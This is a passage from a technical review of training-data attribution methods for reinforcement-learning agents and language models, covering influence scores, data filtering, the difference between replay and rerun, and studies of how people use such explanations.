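As their main check, Hu and colleagues removed all the records with negative return scores from a single round, then retrained from the weights at the start of that round. They repeated this in many rounds across four environments. The new policy usually earned more than the one trained on the full buffer, while removing a similar number of random records usually made the policy worse. The scores therefore help identify which group of records to drop, but this doesn't show that any single record's score is accurate.

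In a stricter test, Liu and colleagues removed subsets of the data from two consecutive rounds of PPO, retrained with newly collected later data, and measured the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Score | Ant (four-legged robot) | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
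| Random | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF, Hu and colleagues' own method, tracks a record's effect through later updates. The TracIn result for Ant has an uncertainty of 0.10, so it may be no better than chance. The test slightly disadvantages TracIn because Hu and colleagues apply it to only one round at a time. But even the best correlation in the table is low, so a user who saw the "most influential" records by any of these scores couldn't assume that removing them would have the largest effect.

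### How a driving habit formed

Hu and colleagues used the action target to study how an agent in Highway, a simulated motorway, learned to slow down when close behind another car. They looked at the highest-scoring records in each round and described three phases.

At first, the top records were those in which the agent slowed down and had a positive advantage, or did something else and had a negative one. The traffic situation hardly mattered. Later, the top records came mostly from situations like the one of interest, with the agent close behind another vehicle. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the top records showed little pattern beyond the original link between action and advantage. The same phases appeared in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm up to a certain height.

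To measure the second phase, they connected records with similar states and calculated how much the scores of connected records differed. The differences fell sharply as the clusters formed. This is one of the few results in the field about how a behaviour develops during training, and a saliency map of the finished agent couldn't have provided it.

Some of the pattern follows from the formula, though. A record with the same action and a positive advantage will tend to have a positive score whenever the two states share weights, as record A did. The similarity measure also comes from the network at the end of training. As the agent's network nears its final form, it should respond similarly to states that the final network treats as similar, so their records should have similar scores. The second phase may therefore mainly show when the agent's way of representing traffic took shape. That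 is still useful to know, but the researchers did not remove the top records to see whether the agent would still have learned to slow down.

The behaviour that needs explaining can also be a pattern across many actions. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10% of requests. Each choice of the song may be fine on its own, and only the frequency needs explaining. They propose, but have not implemented, replacing the log-probability in Hu and colleagues' method with any differentiable measure of a behaviour, such as the average probability of playing that song over a fixed set of requests.

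### Filtering out harmful records

If some records harm learning, removing them before each update should help. Hu and colleagues' filtering algorithm scores every record in the buffer using the weights from the start of the round, then discards a share of those with negative scores. It trains on the rest and collects new data with the improved policy. Scoring took at most a quarter of a second per round, which was less than the training time saved by filtering.

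| Environment | Task | Share of negative records removed | Time saved in matching standard PPO's best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | cross a grid with holes | 50% | 31% |
| MiniGrid | find a goal with a limited view | 12.5% | 72% |
| Acrobot | swing up a two-part arm | 50% | 55% |
| Highway | drive fast without crashing | 50% | 60% |
| LunarLander | land on a pad | 12.5% | 44% |
| BipedalWalker | walk over rough ground | 6.25% | 29% |

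Final returns were also higher than with standard PPO in almost every environment, and random filtering did worse than no filtering. The researchers chose what share of the data to remove in each environment after comparing several shares, with three training runs each, so the table probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. Still, almost any share beat standard training.

Removing every record with a negative score often removed too many. In LunarLander, it reduced the training rounds needed by only 9% on average, compared with 28% for removing one in eight records. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the effects of records don't simply add up. Once the worst records are gone, some of the others may no longer be harmful.

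They also tried simpler filters. In FrozenLake, removing records whose advantage estimates had the wrong sign worked about as well as the influence score. In MiniGrid, the same rule did worse than no filtering, perhaps because the agent rarely visits the same state twice and the corrected estimates are too noisy. Giving more weight to records with large temporal-difference errors also helped in FrozenLake but hurt performance in LunarLander.

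### Tying experiences to parts of the network

PPO discards its records after each round, but agents with a replay buffer can reuse an experience for as long as they train. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* presents a method for such agents, called policy iteration with turn-over dropout (PIToD). Dropout means switching off random parts of a network during training. PIToD gives each experience its own fixed pattern, or mask:

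1. When an experience arrives, draw a random mask that switches on about half of the network.
2. Whenever the agent trains on that experience, use and update only the parts that its mask switches on.
3. To estimate the experience's influence, flip the mask so that only the other half is on, and measure how the agent performs.
4. Subtract the performance of the full network.

The flipped half of the network never trained directly on the experience, so it serves as a substitute for an agent that never had that experience. The same trained network can be used to estimate the influence of every experience.

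Masking single weights made the agents learn badly, so the researchers built each policy and Q-function from 20 small networks and used the masks to switch whole networks on and off. Because a single experience had a negligible effect on performance, they gave each block of 5,000 consecutive experiences a shared mask, so the results describe the influence of blocks rather than single transitions.

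For the humanoid, training and estimating influences took about 140,000 seconds, or a day and a half, instead of the 462 days for retraining. The computing time grows in proportion to the length of training, while for retraining it grows with the square of that length.

The accuracy check measured each block's influence on itself. The half of the network that trained on an experience should predict its outcome better than the half that didn't, and it did for more than 90% of experiences in all four simulated robots. The half that trained on an experience should also choose an action with a higher estimated value in that state. It did for more than 70% of experiences in Hopper, 80% in Walker2d and Ant, and 90% in Humanoid, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

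These tests are weak because they check only the sign of the effect, use only data the network had trained on, and don't compare any estimate with the result of retraining. In a harder test, the researchers added 5,000 experiences whose rewards they had reversed and multiplied by 100. PIToD estimated that these experiences strongly influenced value learning in seven of eight tasks. But it also estimated that they reduced the error of the agent's Q-values, which is odd for data designed to mislead the agent. The researchers suggest that the false rewards interfered with learning from other experiences.

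The two halves also aren't fully separate. Suppose an agent has four small networks. Block 1 trains networks A and B, and block 2 trains A and C. When the agent trains on block 2, the targets come from A and C together, and A has already learned from block 1. Some of block 1's effect therefore reaches C, which is in block 1's flipped half. The proof that the flipped half remains unaffected assumes that each masked network depends almost entirely on its own experience. With 20 networks and hundreds of blocks, that assumption is at most a rough approximation.

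### Repairing poor agents

PIToD improved the two worst Hopper agents. The researchers tried the flipped mask of every block, measured the return of each resulting half-network, and kept the best one if it beat the full network. The same approach lowered the average relative error of Q-values in the two worst Humanoid runs from about 30 to about 20.

The Hopper agent trained long enough to fill about 125 blocks, so the repaired agent is the best of up to 125 half-networks. Some of these would probably beat a poor agent even if the masks were unrelated to experience, for example by leaving out a small network that had learned badly for other reasons. A comparison with 125 random halves would have shown how much of the gain came from removing particular experiences. The search also used up to three million extra environment steps, which would be impractical on a physical robot.

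The researchers used PIToD and found that, as training went on, the oldest experiences had the strongest influence on the value predictions for those same experiences, which suggests that the value networks overfit to early data. They saw no clear pattern like this in the policies. PIToD changes how the agent trains, so the finding may not hold for ordinary agents.

### Choosing data for language models

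Hu and colleagues also applied their filter to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that was learning to write less toxic text. Each record was a prompt with its whole response. Filtering removed about half the data and nearly halved the time per round. The model took 17% as long to match standard PPO's result, and its responses to a different set of prompts were less toxic according to a different detector. The results depended on the return target. A version that used only the advantage at the end of the response worked well, while the original led to the same final level as standard PPO.

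Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score whole responses to maths, physics and social-reasoning questions by comparing each response's gradient with the gradient for imitating a set of worked solutions that people prefer. They discard responses with negative scores and give more weight to those with higher scores. Across five models and three datasets, the share of exactly correct answers was 3 to 13 percentage points higher than with standard PPO. But the worked solutions guided every update, so some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from identifying bad responses.

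Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, attribute progress to the maths problems used as training prompts. Generating new answers to score every problem would be too slow, since generating a batch of answers took nearly nine times as long as training on it. They instead reuse answers the model generated before training and reweight them by how likely the current model is to generate them. In each phase, they score the problems against a small validation set and train on the top 10%.

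With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method needed 2.66 times fewer training steps than using all the data, and was still more than twice as fast with scoring time included. After 1,000 steps, average accuracy on the target benchmarks was 70.3%, compared with 69.4% using all the data and 68.0% using a random 10% at each phase. The gain over random selection shows that the ranking itself helped.

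The same paper shows that a ranking can be useful but rough. Zhu and colleagues compared gradients from the old answers with gradients from new ones for 50 problems. For 40 of them, the two gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. But when the old and new gradients were each used to list the five problems most similar to each one, only 28.8% of the entries matched. Compressing the gradients to save memory adds further error. Rege therefore treats the score as a surrogate, not as the effect of removing a prompt.

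The chosen problems may have helped because of their difficulty and their resemblance to the validation problems. As training went on, the selection shifted towards problems that were harder for the original model, but the current model could solve most of them. By the last phase, 99 of the 100 top-ranked problems for one school-maths benchmark came from that benchmark's own training set. Much of the ranking may therefore reflect subject and difficulty, which is helpful for choosing exercises but does little to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

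### Useful scores and explained decisions

Better training after filtering is evidence that a score can select data, but not that it explains any particular decision. The FrozenLake agent trained about as well after filtering by wrong advantage signs as after filtering by influence score, yet those signs give no information about why the agent turns left in a given square.

To say that an experience explains a decision, a researcher needs a test showing that removing the experience changes the decision. In the two-weight example, record A has the highest score, but without it the policy still goes left 50% of the time, down from 60%. Whether A "explains" going left depends on whether that drop is large enough, so a researcher should report the change in probability along with the score.

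Hu and colleagues could run this test on their method in under two hours. One round of training in Highway takes about 3.3 seconds, so they could remove each of the 2,048 records in turn, retrain the round and measure the probability of slowing down. Keeping the rest of each batch the same would limit the noise from retraining. As a control, they could remove random records that also show the agent slowing down with a positive advantage. If that lowered the probability as much as removing the top-ranked records did, the top-ranked records would be no better an explanation than others of the same kind.

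PIToD can already show which action the flipped half of a network would choose in any state, but because of leakage between the halves, someone would have to check the answer by retraining. For the humanoid, retraining takes about a day and a half per block (462 days for about 300 blocks), so retraining once without each of the five blocks that seem to matter most for one decision would take about a week.

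## Influence when the agent's actions determine its later data

When an agent learns online, its actions determine what it experiences next. Deleting a record from a finished log can therefore give a different estimate of that record's influence than letting the agent learn again without it.

### Two slot machines

An agent chooses between two slot machines. Each play pays 1 or nothing. Machine A pays 80% of the time and machine B 60%. The agent isn't given these rates and starts with an estimate of 0.5 for both. It averages the results from each machine, counting the initial 0.5 as one result, and always plays the machine with the higher estimate, or A if they are tied.

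The agent plays A once and gets no reward, so A's estimate falls to 0.25. It switches to B, which gives a reward often enough to keep B's estimate above 0.25, and never goes back to A. After a few hundred plays, B's estimate has settled near 0.6.

If we delete A's failure from the log and recompute the estimates, A's estimate returns to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.6, so the agent still chooses B. By this test, the failure has no influence on the agent's choice.

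If the agent starts again without learning from that failure, both estimates are still 0.5, so it plays A again. It leaves A only if A's failures ever outnumber its successes, which has a 25% chance of happening. In the other 75% of reruns, it plays A forever. Across all reruns, its long-run winnings average at least 0.75 per play, compared with 0.6 in the recorded run. One unlucky play kept the agent on the worse machine, but this can't be seen in the log because the agent never made the plays of A that would have corrected the mistake.

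### Replay and rerun

Rege defines both interventions by giving each experience a learning weight, normally 1. Setting the weight to 0 means that the experience still happens but the agent learns nothing from it. Let F be the quantity of interest, such as the final policy's expected reward, and let h be the history up to and including the experience. The two effects of removal are

$$\Delta_{\text{replay}} = F(\text{same log},\, w=0) - F(\text{same log},\, w=1)$$

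$$\Delta_{\text{rerun}} = \mathbb{E}[F \mid h,\, w=0] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid h,\, w=1]$$

Replay keeps all the later data as they were. The rerun, which Rege calls a conditional intervention, keeps only the history h and averages over everything that could happen afterwards. It does this for both the original agent and the altered one, because the original agent's later data could also have been different. For example, there was a 40% chance that B would give no reward on its first play. Its estimate would then have fallen to 0.25, and the agent would have gone back to A.

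If the whole history were held fixed instead of h, the rerun would be a replay. Holding less than h fixed would average over runs in which the experience never occurred, so the result would no longer be about that experience.

Most of Rege's theorems concern a very small change in the weight. There, a positive influence means that learning more from the experience raises F, the opposite of the sign for removal. The influence in a rerun then splits into two parts:

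$$I_{\text{rerun}} = \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}} \mid h] + \sum_c \dot Q(c \mid h)\,F(c)$$

Here c is a possible future, $F(c)$ is the final value after it, and $\dot Q(c \mid h)$ is how fast the probability of c changes with the weight. Replay leaves out the sum, which is zero if the experience doesn't affect which data come next, or if all the possible futures end in equally good policies.

The effect of slightly changing a transition's weight can poorly predict the effect of removing it. If the gambler learned slightly less from A's failure, its estimate for A would still be well below 0.5 and it would still switch to B. By this measure, the failure has zero influence on the gambler's next choice, although removing it entirely would reverse that choice.

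### When replay gets the sign wrong

Rege also proves that replay and rerun can give opposite results. The following example adds numbers to the construction in that proof. Machine C always pays and machine D pays 99% of the time. The agent starts with a 25% chance of playing C. It plays C and wins, which raises the chance to 50%, and then it plays once more. Its update is larger after a win on a machine the agent was unlikely to choose.

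| Second play | Final chance of C | Final chance of C without the first win |
|---|---|---|
| C pays | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| D pays | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| D pays nothing (rare) | 50% | 25% |

With the second play held fixed, removing the first win raises the final chance of playing C by about one percentage point on average, which wrongly suggests that winning on C slightly discouraged the agent from playing it. When the agent is rerun without the first win, its chance of playing C the second time falls from 50% to 25%, and its final chance of playing C averages 27% instead of 50%, so the win strongly encouraged the agent to play C.

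Rege's verbal explanation of the theorem describes an unrewarded play that pushes the agent towards the better machine. That doesn't fit the model, in which an unrewarded play changes nothing, and the proof uses a rewarded one. The proof also needs a very large second update, here large enough to take the agent from 50% to 98% after a single win. The theorem shows that a reversal is possible but not how often one happens in real training, and the paper has no numerical experiments.

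### What logged data can reveal

A rerun takes time and may be impossible outside a simulator, so it would be useful to calculate its result from recorded data. Rege proves that replays alone are not enough to calculate that result in general, even if someone replays every possible future and knows how likely each one was.

The proof uses environments that differ in what would have happened without the agent's first lesson. The agent learned that lesson in every recorded run, so the recorded data can't distinguish the environments. After the lesson, an event has a 50% chance of happening in every environment, and the final value depends only on that event. Without the lesson, the chance would have been 98% in one environment and 2% in another. Replay holds the event fixed, so it finds no effect of the lesson in either.

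This obstacle arises when the world responds to the agent's internal state in an unknown way. Usually the agent affects the world only through its actions, and the engineer has the code that determines their probabilities. Rege shows that the result of a rerun can then be calculated by weighting each recorded future by

$$\prod_{s>t} \frac{\pi_{\text{changed}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

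where $x_s$ is the situation at step s and $a_s$ the action taken. These are the same kind of weights that importance sampling uses to evaluate a hospital's treatment rule. The engineer must also know the agent's update rule and be able to work out F from the data. Finally, any future that the changed agent could produce must have been possible for the original agent.

The gambler fails this last condition. Right after A's failure, the original agent would never play A next, whereas the changed agent always would. Occasional random choices would help. If both agents picked a machine at random 10% of the time, the original would play A next with probability 5% and the changed agent with probability 95%. A recorded future that began with A would then have a weight of 95/5 = 19 from that step.

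But only one future in 20 would begin that way. The "recorded data" here also means many runs that share the same history up to the failure, and a training log normally contains only one such run. An engineer who can produce many of them probably has a simulator, and could restart the changed agent from that point instead.

### When a fixed log is enough

Replay and rerun agree on average when the later data don't depend on what the agent has learned. This is true of offline learning, so removing a patient's records and retraining is the right test there. It is also true of off-policy evaluation, where only the estimate can change.

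A fixed log is also the right basis for debugging the calculation that produced a particular agent. An engineer can use the exact replay of Irfan and colleagues to find which log entries gave a table its values, even for an agent that learned online. For an experience in the last round of training, replay and rerun give the same result because there are no later data.

Replay can approximate a rerun well in other cases. For a two-machine gambler whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, Rege proves an upper limit on the gap between replay and rerun. The limit shrinks with the square of the step size but grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. With 100 rounds left, a step size of 0.01 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the limit is 62.5. That is no help when the quantity of interest is a probability, because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

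A test on robots is more encouraging. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) removes one user's corrections from a robot policy that learns online, then compares the result with the policy the robot would have learned without that user. On two tasks, replaying the remaining log in order matched that policy as closely as training noise allowed. Retraining in one pass did worse with users who took over control, because it lost the order of training. In a control experiment with the robot frozen so that its learning couldn't affect the data, replay matched the correct policy exactly.

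In those two tasks, then, either the user's corrections changed the later data very little or the changes hardly mattered to the final policy. The gambler's bad luck mattered so much because it stopped the agent from collecting any more data about A. Replay is probably least reliable for experiences like that, which lead the agent to stop visiting part of the environment.

### Following a record across training rounds

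Rachum and colleagues object that Hu and colleagues' single-round scores don't measure how an update may help the agent collect better data in later rounds. They add that the formula comes from plain gradient descent, while PPO programs usually use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step.

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper by four of the people behind RL-IF, extends the scores over several rounds. It scores records by their effect on a later, better-performing policy but keeps the data from the later rounds fixed. It reports that these scores correlate strongly with the effects of actually removing records. Those removals also leave the later data fixed, so the result tests replay over a longer period.

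Liu and colleagues try to include the change in later data. RL-IF tracks Δ, the small shift in the network's weights that removing a record would cause. Each later update changes the shift by

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{b}H\Big)\Delta + B\,\Delta_{\text{start of round}}$$

where η is the step size, b the batch size and H the curvature of the training loss, summed over the batch. The first term describes how the shift survives further training on the same data. In a network with a single weight, an average curvature of 2 and a step size of 0.1 would leave 80% of the shift after one update and about a third after five. Where the curvature is negative, the shift grows. The term with B is meant to capture the different data that a shifted policy would collect, and it drops out for the rest of the round in which the agent used the record.

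The final score is the remaining shift multiplied by the gradient of the target. A single pass backwards from the end of training gives the scores for every record.

In LunarLander, tracking the effects of records for longer changed some assessments. Two records that looked harmful in the short term helped the agent later. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

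RL-IF's low correlations for Ant and HalfCheetah are the same to two decimal places with or without the data-collection term. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect on later data is often small enough to leave out. But this test spanned only two rounds, while training on these tasks lasts 500 rounds. Their supporting theorem allows for many rounds but assumes a step size that shrinks from round to round.

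The data-collection term is also incomplete in practice, because it accounts for the changed probability of each action in a state but not for the changed probability of reaching that state. For the robot with two doors, it would include the greater chance of going left but not the resulting extra visits to the corridor. This omission may partly explain the finding that the term adds almost nothing.

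The result was different on FrozenLake, where Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs with fresh data to estimate the effects of removing single records, again over two rounds. The correlation was 0.69 with the data-collection term, 0.46 without it, and 0.54 for the single-round score. The last two figures have uncertainties of about 0.16, so their order means little. The step size was 50 times larger and the curvature far lower than in the other two tasks, so changes in later data plausibly mattered more.

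Their filtering method, RINSE, nevertheless omits the term. It trains for up to five rounds, scores every record, discards some of the worst, then goes back and retrains on the rest. The table compares it with standard PPO, whose value is 100% in the middle two columns.

| Environment | Data needed to match PPO | Time needed to match PPO | Extra time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 45% | 64% | 107% |
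| BipedalWalker | 47% | 68% | 62% |
| LunarLander | 50% | 90% | 120% |
| FrozenLake | 54% | 116% | 128% |
| Hopper | 64% | 89% | 72% |
| Ant | 75% | 103% | 112% |

RINSE needed less data in every environment, but in FrozenLake and Ant the extra computation cancelled out the time saved. It would be more useful for a physical robot, where collecting data is slow, than for a fast simulator. Because RINSE retrains on records it already has, its success is evidence about replay but provides little evidence about how a record changes later data.

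### Explaining a behaviour instead of an action

Following a record over many rounds also makes it hard to choose what to measure at the end, because by then the agent may rarely visit the state in which someone first questioned its action. Rachum and colleagues propose using a behaviour measure as the target instead, since it can cover many situations. A behaviour measure is any function m that assigns higher numbers to policies that show more of the behaviour.

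For tailgating, they collect situations in which the agent's car is close behind another and average the probability that the agent does anything except slow down. The set of situations stays fixed, so computing m doesn't require driving the car.

Whether a record appears influential can depend on the choice of target. Suppose removing a record lowers the chance that the car speeds up from 0.9 to 0.3 in one dangerous situation and raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 in another. The record has a large influence on the action in each situation but no influence on the average of the two probabilities. Someone investigating a crash in the first situation would care about the change there, while someone deciding whether the car is safe to sell would care more about the average.

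As a demonstration, Rachum and colleagues trained a driving agent and picked six situations where it veered left, veered right or sped up and then crashed within two steps. Their collision measure is the agent's average probability of repeating those actions. In the first four million steps of training, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalties.

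They don't trace the late crashes to training records. An early record might have contributed by helping the agent learn to survive long enough to practise driving fast, but a single-round score would miss this effect, even with the collision measure as its target. RL-IF accepts any differentiable target, so using it with the collision measure would be a natural next experiment.

The result would still depend on the six situations. Rachum and colleagues point out that one policy may start to overtake 20 metres behind another car and a second policy at 10 metres, so a measure built around 20 metres would miss the second policy's overtaking. A policy may also choose nonsensical actions in situations it never reaches, and the measure would still include them. The collision measure doesn't count crashes, so an agent could improve on all six situations and crash more often in others.

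## What people learn from these explanations

An engineer can test an attribution by removing data and retraining, but this doesn't measure how the explanation affects the person who reads it. Studies with people measure four outcomes: whether they like the explanation, find it plausible, predict the agent better after reading it, or use it to find a fault.

Liking an explanation or being able to predict an agent's behavior doesn't guarantee that a person knows what causes the behavior. Suppose someone tells a passenger that a car brakes at a junction because it once skidded there. The passenger may like this explanation and find it plausible even if the skid never happened. The passenger may also predict the braking perfectly without knowing that a faulty sensor causes it.

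Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers often rely on ratings, which measure only users' opinions. They recommend tasks with a right answer, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal from a list or working out what change in the situation would make it act differently.

### Ratings of success rates

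The largest study of experience-based explanations used ratings. In their 2022 survey, Cruz and colleagues recruited 228 people online and excluded about a fifth for finishing in under five minutes, leaving 183. Each person saw eight robot actions from four scenarios: a grid-world island, a robot moving between rooms, an arm sorting objects and a real robot walking across a floor.

For each action in the survey, the robot's explanation used either a Q-value or a probability of success, chosen at random. For example, it might say it went east because this had a Q-value of −0.411, or because it had a 65.6% chance of reaching the goal. Participants rated each explanation from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). The table separates answers to "why" questions from answers to "why not" questions.

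| Participants | Explanation | "Why" | "Why not" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 non-experts | Q-value | 1.38 | 2.50 | 1.94 |
| 84 non-experts | chance of success | 7.25 | 7.88 | 7.56 |
| 22 experts | Q-value | 7.41 | 7.26 | 7.33 |
| 22 experts | chance of success | 8.58 | 8.15 | 8.36 |

The experts had rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 8 or more out of 10, and the non-experts had rated theirs at 2 or less. Cruz and colleagues tested each type of explanation against the middle of the scale rather than against the other type, but a gap of 5.6 points among non-experts is far too large to be due to chance.

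It's less clear what the gap means, because the technical explanation was a bare number, which is useless to anyone who doesn't know what a Q-value is. Non-experts may have been rejecting the jargon, and might have rated Q-values much higher if the robot had called them "expected points".

The ratings also don't depend on whether the explanations are true. The island figures match those that Cruz's lecture slides give for a single state, but the survey splits them between two squares and gives a Q-value of −0.181 as 0.181. This looks like a mistake that participants had no way to notice. They also gave good ratings to the explanation for the arm, which gave a doubtful 60.8% chance of success for grabbing an object. Giving some participants made-up percentages would have shown how much of the rating came from the format alone.

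Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that participants watched the robots but did no task with them. They leave tests of comprehension and trust to future work.

### Picking the trajectory behind an action

Deshmukh and colleagues tested whether people agree with their trajectory attributions. Ten people who fully understood the grid world saw the agent's action in a cell, along with two trajectories from the attributed cluster, one random trajectory and one from another cluster. Participants first picked the trajectory that best explained the action, then in a second task picked every trajectory they considered relevant.

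In the first task, participants chose an attributed trajectory 70% of the time, averaged over three examples. Two of the four options were attributed trajectories, so guessing would give 50%. If the 30 choices were independent, guessing would produce a result this high about 2% of the time, so participants probably favoured the attributed trajectories. In the second task, about nine of the ten participants picked one particular attributed trajectory, but they picked the other no more often than a random one.

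The unpopular trajectory may have had no effect on the agent, since the method tests only whole clusters, or it may have mattered in a way that people couldn't see. Retraining the agent without that one trajectory would have helped to decide between these explanations, but asking more people would not.

Deshmukh and colleagues treat their attributions as the right answers. They take the 70% agreement as a sign that the method fits human understanding, and the 30% disagreement as a sign that people misjudge what drives an agent and therefore need such tools. Because they count both results in the method's favour, the study can't test whether the method is right.

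In their reproduction, Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked 20 people about two cells, again with two attributed trajectories among four. About 72.5% of the choices were attributed trajectories, and people identified both in about 63% of cases. The researchers concluded that their sample was too small to support the original claim. A larger sample would measure people's agreement with the method more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the attributions were correct.

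### Why a correct attribution can look wrong

Suppose a delivery robot avoids a corridor. One training record shows it hitting a trolley there, and another shows a wheel sensor failing in a different building. The robot uses the corridor again if the sensor record is removed, but not if the trolley record is. Most people shown the two records would pick the trolley collision as the explanation.

A study that scores attributions by human agreement would therefore mark the correct answer as wrong. This is the case where an engineer most needs help, since few people would think to look for the sensor record. A program that only listed trips through the same place with the same action would probably score very well without measuring influence at all.

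It would be better to start with attributions known to be correct and ask whether people can recognise them. Irfan and colleagues' exact replay provides some, because it shows which logged experiences change a driving agent's choice. In 29 of their 46 successful explanations, the agent had already tried the rejected action in the same state and it had ended badly, which most people would probably guess. In another 15, the bad experiences were in the state that the rejected action leads to, which is a little harder to guess.

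Mixing these experiences with other crashes would be a good test of human intuition, but Irfan and colleagues ran no study with people. Their search also covered only the current state and the states that the two competing actions lead to, so it may have missed the most surprising explanations.

### Predicting the agent with experiential explanations

Alabdulkarim and colleagues did test whether explanations help people predict an agent. Their method's extra models, one for each source of reward, are "influence predictors" that learn from the agent's own transitions but have no say in its actions. For source c, the training target is

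$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the reward from that source alone. A high value means that the source is close, whether it's good or bad.

When a user asks why the agent didn't take a different action, the method does the following:

1. Simulate the path the agent will take.
2. Simulate the path it would take after the user's suggested action.
3. Average each predictor's values along both paths.
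4. Turn any clear difference into a sentence.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for falling down the stairs and the predictor's discount factor is 0.5. A state one step from the stairs has an influence of 1, a state two steps away has 0.5, and a state three steps away has 0.25. If going up takes the agent through states that are three, two, one, two and three steps from the stairs, the average is 0.5. If going down keeps it at least four steps away, the average is at most 0.125. The agent can then explain that going up would take it near the stairs and that going down appears safer.

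In the study, 81 participants watched an agent cross a room containing coloured shapes towards a green square, and predicted whether it would go up or down. Some of the shapes were dangerous, but participants weren't told which. The researchers made every first-round prediction wrong by choosing the dangerous shape after the participant had answered. That shape stayed dangerous for the next two rounds. The group sizes below were calculated from the published percentages.

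| Explanation after each round | People | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 21 | 67% |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 19 | 63% |
| None, only the correct answer | 20 | 55% |

The experiential explanations did significantly better than no explanation. They also did better than the other two explanations, though by only four people in the case of the Q-value group. The paper's abstract presents this lead as a finding, but it was not statistically significant.

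The experiential explanations also identified the dangerous shape, for example with the phrase "dangerous blue obstacles", while people had to work this out from the heat maps and Q-values. The task mostly required knowing which shape was dangerous. A group that read only "the agent loses points if it touches a blue square" might have done just as well, without any influence predictors. People did learn something true about the agent, but the study doesn't show that they needed this method to learn it.

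The predictors don't always match the agent's choices. The researchers subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones and picked the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. When the two actions differ, an explanation could give reasons for an action that the agent wouldn't take.

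Participants rated these explanations highest on every question except trust. Those who described their explanation as useful also tended to predict well, with 89% getting both predictions right. The researchers also built a version with 15 predictors for a more complex game but didn't test it with people, so the evidence about prediction comes from a single kind of choice between two paths.

### Finding a fault

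There appears to be no published study, including from 2025 and 2026, that measures whether seeing an agent's past experiences helps people find a fault in it. The closest case is the intensive-care review, but the faults the doctor identified were in the data used to evaluate a policy.

Two studies from 2025 measured how well people find an agent's faults using other kinds of explanation. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, 13 graduate students looked for the trigger that made a simulated car start ramming other vehicles. Eight could search recorded clips of the car by situation, such as "starts in lane 2". The other five watched clips that an algorithm had picked as important. An exact answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1.

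The students who could search scored 1.88 on average, and four of the eight found the exact trigger. The others scored 1.4, and one of the five found it. The group without search had been ahead before using the clips to test their ideas, averaging 2.0 against 1.0. Three of its members then replaced the right answer with a vaguer one, and several complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that letting engineers search a training log may matter as much as ranking its entries.

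The clips showed how the trained car behaved, not the experiences it had learned from. People couldn't have found the trigger in the training records anyway, because the researchers had created the fault by switching between two separately trained policies.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people four videos of an agent failing to make coffee because somebody had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Some also saw generated images of how the agent's surroundings should have looked for it to choose the right action, and these significantly improved people's understanding of why the agent failed. The model that generated the images was trained on the agent's past transitions, but the images show imagined scenes, and the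 failures were caused by changes to the kitchen rather than by the training data.

In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to compare explanation methods by giving each one to an AI coding agent that has to repair a broken reinforcement-learning agent. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair restores. If a healthy agent earns 10 points, the broken one 2 and the repaired one 8, the score is 0.75. If the coding agent reaches 0.5 without any explanation, the method gets credit only for the extra 0.25.

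The proposal has no results yet, and none of the methods it lists traces behaviour to training data. Such a method would suit some of the planned faults well. For example, if a cooling system were trained on summer weather and then used in winter, the most influential records would all come from warm days. But another planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes an agent settle for small rewards nearby. No single record would look wrong in that case, and an engineer could waste a lot of time going through them.

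Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one explanation method will lead to worse repairs than no explanation would, by drawing attention to something true but irrelevant. Lists of past experiences seem especially prone to this, because a dramatic crash is hard to ignore even if removing it from the agent's stored experience changes nothing.

Researchers could directly test whether these lists help people find faults. They could reverse the rewards in a few training records and confirm by retraining that those records cause bad behaviour. They could then give one group of engineers the top-ranked records, a second group random records of the same behaviour, and a third group a searchable log. They would count how many engineers in each group find the reversed rewards and measure how well the repaired agents perform.
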